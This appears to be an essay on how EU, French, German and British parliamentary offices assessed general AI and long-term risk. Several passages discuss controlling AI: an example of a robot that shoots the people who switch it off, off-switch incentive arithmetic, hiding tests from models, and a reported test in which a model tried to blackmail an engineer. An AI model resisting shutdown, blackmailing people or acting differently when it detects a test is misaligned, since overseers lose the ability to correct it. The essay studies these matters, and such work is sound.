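The 2020 study lists over 100 measures under 21 themes. Boucher presents them as a range of possibilities and does not rank them. About five bear directly on general AI or conscious machines:

- **Slow down.** Governments could limit research to small steps and give experts and the public time to judge each one. Boucher refers to Bostrom's point that a gradual rise in machine intelligence would be easier to manage than a sudden one.
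- **Talk early.** Countries and companies could work together on self-improving AI and artificial consciousness, so that they already know each other if an emergency arises.
- **Ban some research.** Boucher warns that without wide agreement it would continue in secret or move to countries that do not enforce the ban.
- **Install off switches.** These only help once someone notices a problem, which may be too late, so he considers them a last resort.
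- **Wall the AI off.** Developers could keep it away from the internet, or build an "oracle" that does nothing but answer questions.

Two of these resemble proposals from the 2018 collection. Metzinger had asked for a ban on research into artificial consciousness, mainly to prevent suffering in machines. Häggström had discussed isolating a superintelligence, but reported that most researchers expected this to work only briefly, a conclusion Boucher leaves out. Since then, developers have mostly connected their models to the internet and let them run programs instead of isolating them.

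The precautionary principle could have been the strongest measure for general AI. As Boucher explains it, developers of a potentially dangerous technology would have to show that it is safe, instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. He suggests applying the principle to driverless cars in crowded places, but does not discuss it for general AI.

### The off switch

Bird and colleagues, of the University of the West of England, reviewed the ethical problems of AI and the many codes and institutes created in response. They discussed superintelligence in a section on public trust, where they wrote that people should always have the final say over AI because fear of losing control could damage trust in it. That section is an odd place to discuss extinction, which would be a problem even if everyone trusted AI.

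They do, however, describe how researchers were trying to keep machines under control. One example, from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, is a chess robot that learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night, because being off leaves it less time to improve its game. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had worked out how to train certain systems so that they do not learn to avoid interruptions. Another idea was a button that moves the AI, without its noticing, into a simulated world where it can pursue its rewards without doing harm.

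The most interesting proposal, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is to keep the AI uncertain about what people want. Bird and colleagues give it one sentence, but some simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

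0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the robot leaves the switch alone and the owner stops it whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot with the same goals as its owner therefore has a reason to keep the switch.

But owners make mistakes. If the owner judges correctly with probability *q*, the value of leaving the switch alone is 10*q* − 4, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 60%. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, the owner has to be right more than 90% of the time. The method therefore works worst with a machine that is very confident and cleverer than the person holding the switch, which is the case that worries people who fear superintelligence.

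Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected that an off switch is used only after a system has gone wrong. They wanted to test AI continually in simulated situations and to hide the testing from it. Hiding the tests looks wiser now that developers have found models behaving differently when they detect a test, but it also looks harder.

Existential risk is the last of 12 kinds of harm that Bird and colleagues found in the codes. They quote an analogy from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, in which someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way. Much of the rest of the passage is about autonomous weapons. Their list of gaps that laws or guidelines should fill includes benefit-sharing, responsibility, the exploitation of workers, energy use and effects on human relationships, but not existential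 risk.

### The other studies

The third briefing of March 2019, *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (Kritikos, 2019), covered law and ethics. Mihalis Kritikos, who worked in the same unit as Boucher, writes that "the advent of strong AI" challenges legal ideas such as autonomy and privacy. "Strong AI" is another name for general AI, which Boucher described that month as remote. Kritikos probably meant machines that learn and act without supervision, and this confusion over terms supports Boucher's rule.

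In spring 2019, STOA also published two studies on algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a loan or a job. *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* covers their opportunities and risks, and *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* covers how to hold their users responsible.

According to STOA (2020), *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*, published in June 2020, was meant to turn ethical principles that organisations had already adopted into recommendations for particular groups. The study deals with governments' own use of AI, and its abstract proposes that they log their ethical decisions before they start using a system. The log would record who accepted which risk, and it could be used for complex systems as well as simple ones.

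In 2021 Boucher wrote a single-sheet note, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* He had already warned in the 2020 study against calling AI development a race, because this suggests one finish line and one winner. Countries that think they are in a race feel they have to copy whoever is ahead, and may cut standards to keep up.

| Publication | General AI and long-term risk | Space | Related advice |
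|---|---|---|---|
| *How artificial intelligence works*, March 2019 | Definitions and possible routes | About a quarter of 10 pages | Keep current and speculative AI apart |
| *Why artificial intelligence matters*, March 2019 | Runaway AI, loss of autonomy, conscious machines | About a quarter of 8 pages | Be specific about methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities |
| *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, March 2019 | "Strong AI" as a legal problem | A few sentences | Safeguard human oversight |
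| Two studies of algorithms, spring 2019 | Not their subject | – | Hold users of algorithms to account |
| *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, March 2020 | Extinction, described as unlikely, and off switches | Under 3 of about 90 pages | Give people the final say |
| Boucher's study, June 2020 | Routes, runaway AI, loss of autonomy, conscious machines | About 7 of 60 pages | About 5 of over 100 measures |
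| *From ethics to policy*, June 2020 | Not its subject | – | Log ethical decisions before using AI |
| Note on metaphors, 2021 | Not its main subject | One sheet in all | Choose metaphors carefully |

### The special committee and the years after ChatGPT

The Parliament was also giving AI a more permanent place in its work. STOA's Centre for Artificial Intelligence had existed since December 2019. In *New STOA study on artificial intelligence* (2020), Boucher called his study timely because MEPs had just voted to set up a special committee on AI in a digital age. The Parliament later extended the committee's original 12-month term.

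A report by the European Parliament (2020) on the ethics of AI lists five STOA publications among its background documents, including Kritikos's briefing, the study by Bird and colleagues and the 2018 essays. Its drafters therefore at least knew of the essays, but such lists are long and do not show how each document influenced the report.

MEPs adopted the special committee's report in May 2022. They warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership, although Boucher had asked them not to call it a race. They wanted the EU to set standards for the world, and they wanted public debate to focus on AI's potential to complement people.

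In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, another part of the Parliament's research service published a short note called *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a term for models that can do many different things. The note dealt mainly with privacy, copyright, liability and disinformation. That October, STOA published one of its single-sheet notes, *What if generative artificial intelligence became conscious?* Three years earlier, Boucher had described conscious AI with emotions and free will as perhaps the most distant possibility.

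### Sound priorities or a blind spot?

These publications say little about long-term risk, for good reasons. In 2019 and 2020, AI that nobody would call general was already harming people. Bird and colleagues mention fatal accidents with partly automated cars, and Boucher describes software for parole decisions that discriminated against black prisoners. The Commission was preparing a law, which MEPs could amend to address such cases. They had far less idea what to put in a law on superintelligence. STOA had also just devoted a whole collection to the subject.

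Many of Boucher's measures for existing AI would also help with more powerful systems. He suggests compulsory audits with access to a system's inner workings, because the car emissions scandal showed that testing the finished product is not always enough. He also wants to protect whistleblowers. Brundage now asks for much the same in his work on the most advanced models. Adopting these measures in 2020 would have left a parliament better prepared for general AI, whether or not its members believed in it.

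The number of pages is defensible, but Boucher's division of AI into two groups is a more serious fault. Narrow AI meant existing systems that did one thing, and general AI meant speculative systems that would do many. Large language models soon fitted neither description, because they were on sale and did many things. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had the same gap. Boucher's glossary defines general AI as showing intelligence "in a wide range of contexts and problem spaces", and the leading models of late 2026 arguably meet that definition. They still fall short of Bird and colleagues' example, a robot that can cook for an elderly person, wash up and help them into the bath.

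Boucher wanted people to label claims about future AI as "speculative". But the label doesn't distinguish something that may happen in two years from something that may never happen, and it gives nobody a reason to check again. He could have listed a few developments that should make MEPs reopen the question, such as one system learning many unrelated tasks, or AI doing much of the work of building its successors. The first has happened, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

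Someone would have had to watch for these signs. Boucher's 100 or so suggested measures included outside observatories that could monitor developments in AI and advise on how to respond. Six years later, in November 2026, MEPs called for an AI observatory within the Parliament.

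## What did French and other national briefings mean by calling superintelligence a myth?

France's parliament had looked into the fear of AI a year before STOA published its four essays. In *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), Claude de Ganay of the National Assembly and Dominique Gillot of the Senate argued for AI that is controlled, useful and demystified. They wrote the report for OPECST, the joint office of the two chambers.

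The French verb *démystifier* comes from *mystification*, a hoax, and the rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, call an imminent superintelligence a *fantasme*, a fantasy. Calling superintelligence a myth, a fantasy or science fiction can mean that it is impossible, that it is remote, or that talking about it distracts people from present harms. De Ganay and Gillot deny that it is impossible and insist that it is remote. They also suspect that some of the talk is a distraction, but do not claim this.

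### How the rapporteurs worked

The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for the study on 29 February 2016, about two weeks before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. OPECST approved the rapporteurs' plan in June, and the coming elections stopped parliamentary work the following February, which left the rapporteurs little more than six months. They set aside military uses and most medical ones and concentrated on ethics, partly to avoid proposing binding rules that might slow innovation.

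They interviewed researchers, visited Switzerland, Britain, Belgium and the United States, and held public hearings on 19 January 2017, which over 97,000 people watched live on Facebook. In Oxford they met Nick Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong. They also met Stuart Russell and visited OpenAI, so they had access to the people who make the strongest case for worrying about superintelligence.

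The report includes little of that case. It devotes seven pages to the "singularity", which the rapporteurs define as the passage from narrow AI to general, or "strong", AI. Those pages cite more than a dozen people, most of them sceptics. One sentence mentions Armstrong's warning that strong AI might arrive sooner than expected. A footnote cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but doesn't explain its argument. Three of the sceptics worked for Facebook, Google and IBM. They knew the technology well, but their employers also had an interest in keeping the public calm.

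### Possible, but a fantasy

Showing that superintelligence is impossible would require an argument that covers every machine anyone could build. Bentley tried to provide one with his laws of intelligence. De Ganay and Gillot write that denying the possibility of strong AI makes no sense, but some of their arguments imply that it is impossible.

They say, for instance, that alarmists forget that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation. If that were true in the sense their argument requires, no computer could ever match human intelligence. They also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions in Chinese and uses a book of rules to write answers. People outside take the person for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following rules is not the same as understanding.

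A machine may not really understand what it says, but the answers in Searle's story are still good. Like Boucher's demand for real understanding, Searle's argument is about whether machines have minds, not about what they can do.

The rapporteurs' other examples are fair points about the limits of AI in 2017, but they don't show that later machines would have the same limits. AlphaGo could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner at Go can. The computer scientist Laurence Devillers told the rapporteurs that it was pointless to compare AlphaGo with a human player because the machine had a hundred engineers behind it.

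The claim that superintelligence is remote needs different evidence, such as forecasts from people with a good record, or a list of missing abilities and an estimate of how fast researchers are adding them. In the official English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the rapporteurs call the reality of the threat "uncertain" in the long run and its imminence in the short or medium term "just a fantasy". In the full report, they also say that nobody can prove when strong AI will come. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can know the date, nobody can rule out the medium term. The rapporteurs also do not say how many years the medium term covers.

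Müller and Bostrom's survey was already available, and its median estimate was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. The survey was small, and superintelligence would presumably take longer, but a 10% chance within seven years is too high to call a fantasy.

The rapporteurs' best evidence comes from Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook. He had said in a Paris lecture that there would be no truly intelligent machines until researchers solved unsupervised learning, in which a program learns without people labelling its examples. He thought this might take years or decades, and admitted that nobody knew. His claim is useful to legislators because they can check later whether machines still lack this ability. By 2020 language models were learning much from unlabelled text by predicting the next word. LeCun does not think this is enough for human-level intelligence, but it was a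 good reason to revisit the question.

Nearly ten years on, nobody has built a machine that clearly exceeds humans at everything, so the rapporteurs were right about the short term. But their examples are out of date. General-purpose models can now hold a conversation and recognise a cat. De Ganay and Gillot also argued that AI would complement people, citing chess, where they said a human and a machine together could beat any machine alone. The best chess programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

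### A cloud of smoke

When OPECST met to adopt the report on 14 March 2017, de Ganay questioned the motives of Elon Musk and the big American technology companies. They were funding work on AI ethics that he thought gave too much attention to the danger of human extinction. He wondered whether they wanted to distract people from privacy and the use of personal data. He said that he and Gillot had not settled the question and gave the companies the benefit of the doubt.

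That was sensible, because they had no evidence either way. To show that superintelligence is a distraction, someone would have to find that attention to it takes parliamentary time, research money or press coverage away from present harms. Musk's motives would not settle this and have no bearing on whether the danger is real. The rapporteurs' own report is slight evidence against the idea, because it discussed the singularity and still devoted more than 200 pages to jobs, biased data, liability and much else.

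De Ganay and Gillot recommend that people should always be able to interrupt an AI system, a safeguard they borrowed from the people they found alarmist. They credit Google with the idea of a "red button", which drew on work on interruptions by Orseau and Bostrom's colleague Armstrong. The roboticist Raja Chatila told the rapporteurs that it is already too late by the time anyone presses such a button, so operators should watch a system constantly for early signs of trouble. The rapporteurs add that stopping a system abruptly can itself have serious consequences.

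OPECST's president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, wanted the conclusion to state that every robot or AI must remain under human control. Gillot agreed, but the published conclusion does not mention it. Le Déaut had more success at the Council of Europe, whose parliamentary assembly adopted a recommendation based on another of his reports that April. It calls for people to keep control of machines and to be able to withdraw any power they give them. The Rathenau Institute, which does technology assessment for the Dutch parliament, wrote the expert study for that report and proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact. Both respond to technology people were already using or about to use.

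### A different answer from Washington

The rapporteurs also reviewed three reports on AI from the White House. The main one, from October 2016, accepted the view of most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified.

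This is a better argument than calling the fears a fantasy, because it does not require anyone to know the future. It works for safety research, which is useful in either case, but not for a proposal such as Metzinger's to ban a line of research. The White House also wanted companies to tell the government when important milestones were likely to be reached soon.

| Source | Impossible? | Remote? | A distraction? |
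|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | No | Yes, by decades | Not claimed, since the same policies suit both cases |
| De Ganay and Gillot, 2017 | No, though some of their arguments imply it | Yes | Suspected |
| Bentley, 2018 | Close to it | He distrusts all forecasts | Yes |
| Boucher, 2019–20 | No | Yes, without a breakthrough | No, but he wants current and speculative AI kept apart |

Refuting all four would take four different arguments. Faster progress in AI is evidence against Boucher and the White House, but not against Bentley's complaint that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from road safety.

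### Films and headlines

There is a good case for briefings like the French one. In a 2016 poll by the French firm IFOP, 65% of people in France said they were worried about machines becoming more autonomous, and 67% thought AI could improve people's lives. The French government put the share of worried people at 36% in Britain and 22% in the United States. An association against AI, founded in France in 2015, wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. Its website's background used stills from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix*. De Ganay and Gillot met its president and thought he argued well but went too far.

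A legislator who pictures the Terminator may try to ban the wrong thing, or may miss a problem unlike those in films. A program trained on biased data, for example, will repeat the bias without any hostility. The rapporteurs feared that people would mistake such near-term problems for science fiction and ignore them. This is probably their strongest reason for wanting to demystify AI, and it holds whether or not superintelligence is possible.

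Many of their 15 proposals follow from it. They wanted school computing lessons that cover AI, educational television, ethics courses for engineers, and a national institute to lead public debate on ethics. They also wanted algorithms that are safe, transparent and fair, an international charter if possible, and no excessive legal constraints on research.

### From uncertain to unlikely

But the rapporteurs also wanted to reassure people, as they say in the introduction, although de Ganay told his colleagues that they had started without preconceptions. In a section heading, they call the singularity a possible long-term risk, but in the conclusion they describe the long-term threat as "not certain". They want their proposed public information campaign to explain that strong AI "remains unlikely". Presenting the report to OPECST, Gillot blamed public distrust of AI largely on mistaken visions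 of catastrophe spread by ignorant people.

Nothing the rapporteurs found justifies going from uncertain to unlikely. It is a change of tone, but a deputy who read only the proposal, or a viewer who saw the campaign, would take it for a finding. In the last of their 15 proposals, the rapporteurs go further and call for vigilance about alarmist portrayals of AI, with checks on advertising and more balanced teaching in journalism schools. They add that this must respect freedom of expression, and they also oppose companies using "AI" as a marketing label. They do not propose similar vigilance about reassuring portrayals.

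De Ganay and Gillot are least fair about the open letter of January 2015, which they blame for starting the alarm. They say there was "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind it. But the letter came with a paper, co-written by Russell, setting out research that might keep AI reliable, secure and under control. LeCun signed the letter, as did Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, whom the rapporteurs also cite in support of their view because he said that nobody can predict when strong AI will arrive.

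De Ganay and Gillot took one long-term question seriously. LeCun had said that people would eventually need to work out how to align the values of machines with human ones, and the two agreed that this was worth asking at once. However, none of their proposals mentions it by name. Their colleagues did not press them on it, and discussed taxing robots, the shortage of women in research and the need for a more European approach before adopting the report unanimously.

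### After ChatGPT

The rapporteurs knew that their work would go out of date and asked OPECST to continue it in 2017 and 2018. Le Déaut pointed out that they would first have to be re-elected, and that the office cannot take up a subject unless someone in parliament refers it. The office did not produce a follow-up until November 2024, more than seven years later.

The governing bureaux of both chambers requested the new report on the initiative of their presidents, which is a rare procedure. At the OPECST meeting that examined it, members heard that it was meant to extend the work of 2017 because AI is constantly changing. This implies that an assessment of AI soon goes out of date, but it is not a retraction of what the office had published about superintelligence.

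In *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) returned to the history of AI and its place in science fiction. They also compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 other national strategies and analysed about ten plans for governing AI worldwide. They made 18 recommendations, five of them for France to support at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

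The White House changed its position more openly. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it listed evading human control among the dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, more because of the election than because of new research on AI.

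## How did Germany's Bundestag assess AI and its long-term prospects?

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, assigned the study of AI to a commission of 38 people, whereas France's parliament had appointed two rapporteurs. The commission produced a report of about 800 pages in October 2020. It discussed human-level AI briefly on page 50, then turned to systems already in use. Four years earlier, TAB, the Bundestag's permanent office of technology assessment, had considered the more dramatic predictions about AI and found them largely speculative.

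### Nineteen members and nineteen experts

The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed in May 2018 to propose the commission. The CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian wing of the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, published their decision. In it, the parties describe AI mostly as an economic opportunity and want Germany to lead in innovation. The Bundestag set up the commission that June, with a broader mandate than the coalition's decision suggests. The commission had to investigate how AI affects society, the economy and the environment, and recommend what lawmakers should do.

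Half the 38 were members of the Bundestag and half were experts from outside parliament and government, who had a full vote. Seven of the 19 Bundestag members were Christian Democrats and four were Social Democrats. The AfD (far right), the FDP (liberal), the Left and the Greens had two each. Each party also named as many experts as it had members among these 19. According to the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, its four experts were a robotics researcher, a trade union leader, a lawyer and a specialist from a network on digital society.

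The commission divided the work among six project groups: business, government, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. The groups on business, government and health published provisional results in December 2019, and the others followed in 2020. Each group wrote a report, and the full commission then added a general part on subjects common to all six, such as data, law and ethics.

Members who objected to the agreed text could attach a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), and others could attach a reply. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, 71 dissenting opinions and six replies. Some disagreements appeared earlier, in the groups' provisional results. In a footnote to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), a minority of the business group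 opposed subsidising AI as such and wanted public money only for AI that serves the common good.

Although the Christian Democrats were in government, they and their experts had only 14 of the 38 votes and could be outvoted. They dissented from the summary's chapters on data and on people and society, the second partly because of its recommendations on media markets. The experts did not always follow the party line. Six signed the dissent on data, but only four of them signed the one on people and society.

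### How public was it?

The first sitting, on 27 September 2018, was open to the public and broadcast on parliamentary television. Aljoscha Burchardt, an AI researcher whom the FDP had named, described it the next day in a discussion printed by FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. When the moderator asked how ordinary people, the "foot soldiers", could take part, Burchardt said they had been able to attend that sitting, though not much had happened yet.

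Bundestag committees normally met in private at the time, and the commission also did much of its work that way. The Bundestag's *Die 15. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) marks the agenda for a retreat from Friday afternoon to Saturday morning as "not public".

The commission could partly answer complaints about secrecy. According to the official English summary (Bundestag, 2020), it published the experts' presentations and the project groups' provisional results, opened an online platform for citizens in spring 2020, and took questions during a live broadcast of its findings that September. Covid-19 forced it to cancel planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. Outsiders could therefore read most of what the commission heard, but they could not watch it negotiate. Meeting in private makes it easier for politicians to give way, but it also leaves the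 dissenting opinions as the main public evidence of who wanted what.

### Page 50

The commission avoided a formal definition of AI. Some members had repeatedly criticised the term as awkward and emotionally charged, because it encourages exaggerated hopes and fears. In its report (printed paper 19/23700, p. 48), the commission instead describes AI systems as intelligent systems that people design to solve complex problems by collecting and analysing data and then behaving suitably.

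The passage on human-level AI is on page 50 and makes three claims:

- No AI system comes anywhere near human abilities.
- Scientists disagree about how near such systems can ever come.
- It is very unlikely that a system of this kind will arrive in the short or medium term.

The commission therefore concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or that it could realistically expect within a few years. In the chapter on ethics, it also warns readers not to expect a machine to learn or judge as humans do merely because people use those words about it.

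This is more careful than the French report of 2017, because the commission does not call human-level AI a fantasy and admits that scientists disagree. Like de Ganay and Gillot, however, it leaves the "medium term" undefined. The commission was right if it meant five years, but if it meant 15, the forecast runs until 2035 and may well fail. The first claim was reasonable in 2020, but AI's recent results in mathematics have made it out of date.

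The third claim is a good reason for a commission with two years and six subjects to focus on other things, but a weaker reason for a parliament to do nothing, because how much preparation a risk deserves also depends on how bad it would be and how long the preparation takes. The commission's summary does not mention strong AI, superintelligence or human extinction. It describes AI systems as a powerful tool, "but ultimately just a tool", a description that Häggström and others doubt would fit a superintelligence.

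The summary marks three dissents, two by the Christian Democrats and one by the Left on business and work. None of them is about strong AI.

### What the commission recommended

The commission thought stopping the spread of AI was neither possible nor sensible, and wanted Germany and Europe to lead in developing it. Its guiding idea was "human-centred" AI, which should serve people's well-being and dignity and leave them in control of their own lives. Much of the summary is about making data easier to share, funding research, helping start-ups and teaching people about AI.

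The commission was most precise about existing law. Germany's constitution entitles people to challenge official decisions in court. When an official has discretion, the court has to know the reasons for the decision to review it, and neural networks could not provide them. The commission therefore concluded on pages 76 and 77 that such systems cannot be used for discretionary decisions as long as they remain black boxes. For example, a tax office could let software calculate a bill, because the law fixes the result, but could not let it decide whether to waive a debt out of fairness.

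That argument still holds because even a far more capable system would fail the same test if nobody could find out why it made a decision. Today's chatbots readily give reasons, so a court would now have to ask whether those reasons actually explain the decision.

| Recommendation, 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Much more money for AI research | The government raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion in December 2020 |
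| Regulate sector by sector (members disagreed about sorting AI into general risk classes) | The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes across most sectors |
| No urgent need for special liability rules | The EU replaced its 1985 product liability law in 2024, and the new one expressly covers software |
| Give employees more say over AI at work | Since 2021, German law has made it easier for works councils to bring in an expert on AI |
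| Legal limits on political microtargeting | An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025 |
| Work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons | UN talks continue, but there is no treaty |

Most of these measures came from Brussels, and many other people had been asking for them, so it is hard to say what the commission contributed. Members asked how the federal government (Bundesregierung) would work the commission's findings into its AI strategy, and it answered that the cabinet would soon adopt an update. The new spending plan came five weeks after the 800-page report, which left the ministries little time to absorb it, although they had already had the provisional results of three groups for almost a year.

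### Too slow, or too friendly to business?

Some members of the Bundestag had worried about this delay. In a formal question that the Bundesregierung (2020) answered that April, they urged the government to act on the provisional results at once. According to the Bundestag paper, they feared that others would settle matters in the meantime, and said it would be "fatal" to leave the subject to the next parliament. The commission had partly anticipated the problem by publishing those results early, including its first recommendations.

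Speed mattered less than it might have, because few German companies used AI yet. The Bundestag's work and education group, *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), put the share at 6% in 2020. The group thought AI was changing too quickly and had too many uses for detailed rules, and it preferred laws that set a framework and enable others to fill in the details.

Nearly all the parties approved the final report, but the Left abstained. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, quotes Petra Sitte, one of the party's members on the commission, as saying that the report defines Germany's development only in terms of competition with the United States and China. She felt it lacked proposals for a different European approach based on social and democratic values. Her criticism is a little unfair, since the report recommends a ban on autonomous weapons and a tax on platforms' AI-based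 services, but she was right that competitiveness is a theme in most of it.

Business groups took the opposite position. eco (2020), the internet industry's association, urged legislators not to look only at the risks or hold back innovation with strict rules in advance. Bitkom (2020), the main association of German digital companies, praised the report as a mammoth work that would be useful for years. One of Bitkom's senior managers, Susanne Dehmel, had been an expert member, so the association was not a neutral judge.

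Lothar Schröder, the trade union leader among the Social Democrats' experts, published a comparison of the report with 21 demands of his union, ver.di. He found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-funded part-time leave for training and protection for whistleblowers. The 15 included demands that AI always be demonstrably controllable and that machines never give people orders. Someone worried about superintelligence could support both, though ver.di was presumably thinking of workplaces such as warehouses and call centres.

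### TAB, the permanent office

TAB has advised the Bundestag since 1990. It belongs to the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe and has offices in Berlin. The Bundestag pays for the work, but the institute is responsible for the science.

Committees and parliamentary groups propose TAB's main subjects, a small group of rapporteurs from the parties discusses the proposals with TAB, and the committee responsible for research and technology assessment decides which to study. TAB's staff then carry out the study, usually with commissioned expert reports, and set out policy options. No member of parliament has to agree with the text, so it has no dissenting opinions.

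TAB's main report on the long-term prospects of AI came out of a project on the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines. *Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzungen* (TAB 2015) explains that two fields were driving this blurring. Neurotechnology connects the brain or nervous system directly to machines, so far mainly to diagnose or treat patients. AI and robotics aim to build machines that act as independently as possible and so come to resemble people. TAB chose the same theme for its 25th anniversary celebration in the Bundestag in December 2015 (TAB 2016).

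The 172-page report, *Technologies and visions of the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines*, followed in July 2016. Kehl and Coenen (2016) found many expectations about the future largely speculative. They did not think it likely that technology would improve human nature on a large scale in the foreseeable future, or that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly make themselves cleverer. But they thought the boundary between humans and machines was already dissolving in subtler ways.

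One question the project raised was what people regard as genuinely human and want to keep machines away from. TAB chose care as the example for a follow-up study. Robots can spare nurses' backs by lifting patients out of bed, but when they keep patients company, they replace something that many people think only another person can give. In 2020 TAB also published reports on autonomous weapons and on discrimination by algorithms.

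TAB's paper on ChatGPT shows how quickly an office of this kind can work. The committee commissioned it on 10 February 2023 (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*), ten weeks after OpenAI had released the chatbot, and Steffen Albrecht finished it in another ten weeks. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023) explains how language models work, where people might use them and what the effects might be. It describes a system that can write whole essays or computer programs in a very short time.

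According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), the committee received the paper in time to use it as the basis for a public session with invited experts on 26 April, which was broadcast live. The study commission had taken 28 months from its creation to its report, but its subject was far larger, and TAB had already been following language models for some time before anyone requested the paper.

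### What is strong AI, and should parliament plan for it?

TAB and the study commission both told the Bundestag that the most dramatic developments were unlikely any time soon, but the commission meant machines coming near human abilities, while Kehl and Coenen, for TAB, meant an explosion in machine intelligence. Machines could come near human abilities without such an explosion if companies built one that did most human jobs but improved only as fast as its engineers and their budgets allowed. TAB's finding alone gave members no reason to rule out such a machine, which would be enough to upset the labour market.

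Another paper, submitted to a Bundestag committee during the parliamentary term before the commission's, uses a third test, under which strong AI must be conscious and act intelligently and flexibly on its own initiative. By that standard, a machine that outperformed people at everything would still count as weak AI if it were not conscious. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, traces the distinction between weak and strong AI to the 1980s and says that people now use "AGI" for anything from a technical specification to a vision of the future. It blames this loose usage for inflated expectations and distorted public debate.

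The commission's test is the most useful of the three for a parliament, because members can check at least roughly what a machine can do, but not whether it is conscious.

The commission set strong AI aside and planned for systems it expected within a few years. Some of its advice would be useful anyway, such as its request for a reliable database on AI's economic effects and regular monitoring. However, it wanted these mainly to steer economic policy, and it did not name a development that should make the Bundestag reconsider the position on page 50. TAB considered the predictions worth studying because ideas about the future influence what people fund and fear now. It then focused on care.

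The bigger difference is that a study commission dissolves once it has reported, so nobody is responsible for correcting its forecasts when the facts change. TAB can return to a subject within weeks, but only if the committee asks it to. On strong AI, the Bundestag would have benefited most from using the two in turn, with TAB checking every year or two whether the commission's three claims still held.

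### Autonomous AI returns to the Bundestag

The long-term risks have since come up again in the Bundestag, though on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the Bundesregierung (2025) answered a formal question from the AfD about the risks of AI systems that act autonomously and about the oversight of AI safety research. The AfD argued that fundamental risks were no longer just theoretical because experiments had begun to show them, and it cited two recent cases. One was in the news on 23 May 2025, so it was probably Anthropic's report, published the day before, that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Any parliamentary group can ask such a question and the government has to reply, but no study or vote follows.

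Most of the recent legislative work has been about applying the EU's AI Act. The Bundestag's digital committee held a public hearing on the implementing bill on 23 March 2026. Sombetzki (2026) gave written evidence for it in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions. Such a bill can do little about the most advanced models, because the Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising them.

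North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament has gone further. Its own study commission on AI heard from experts about infrastructure and supply chains on 5 March 2026. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* (2026), a statement written for that hearing and published by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, has a section on artificial superintelligence. But it mainly calls on governments to treat generative AI as a high-risk technology on economic and, above all, environmental grounds.

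The clearest challenge to page 50 has come from outside parliament. In July 2026 Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) called general AI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even sooner, and Germany insufficiently prepared for it. Bitkom bases the dates on the views of AI researchers and prominent individuals, on forecasting platforms and on current trends. Its members would profit from a national AI programme, and "plausible" is weaker than "likely". But Bitkom had expected the commission's report to serve as a reference work for years, and less than six years later it asked the government to prepare for the kind of AI that the report had set aside.

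## What did Britain's Parliament learn about AI from its science office and committees?

Britain's Parliament, like Germany's, has a permanent office of experts, but the British office usually publishes far shorter documents. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It is best known for the POSTnote, a four-page briefing that summarises the research on a subject and makes no recommendations. Recommendations come from select committees, groups of MPs or peers who hold hearings, publish a report and get a reply from the government. A member unsure whether to worry about general AI could turn to POST or a select committee.

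### How POST writes a briefing

POST's advisers propose subjects that may soon matter to Parliament, and a board of parliamentarians and outside experts decides which ones become POSTnotes. According to Bournemouth University (2020), which passed on POST's appeal for contributors and reviewers, the board approved notes in spring 2020 on AI and healthcare, vaccine technologies, distance learning and the regulation of product sustainability.

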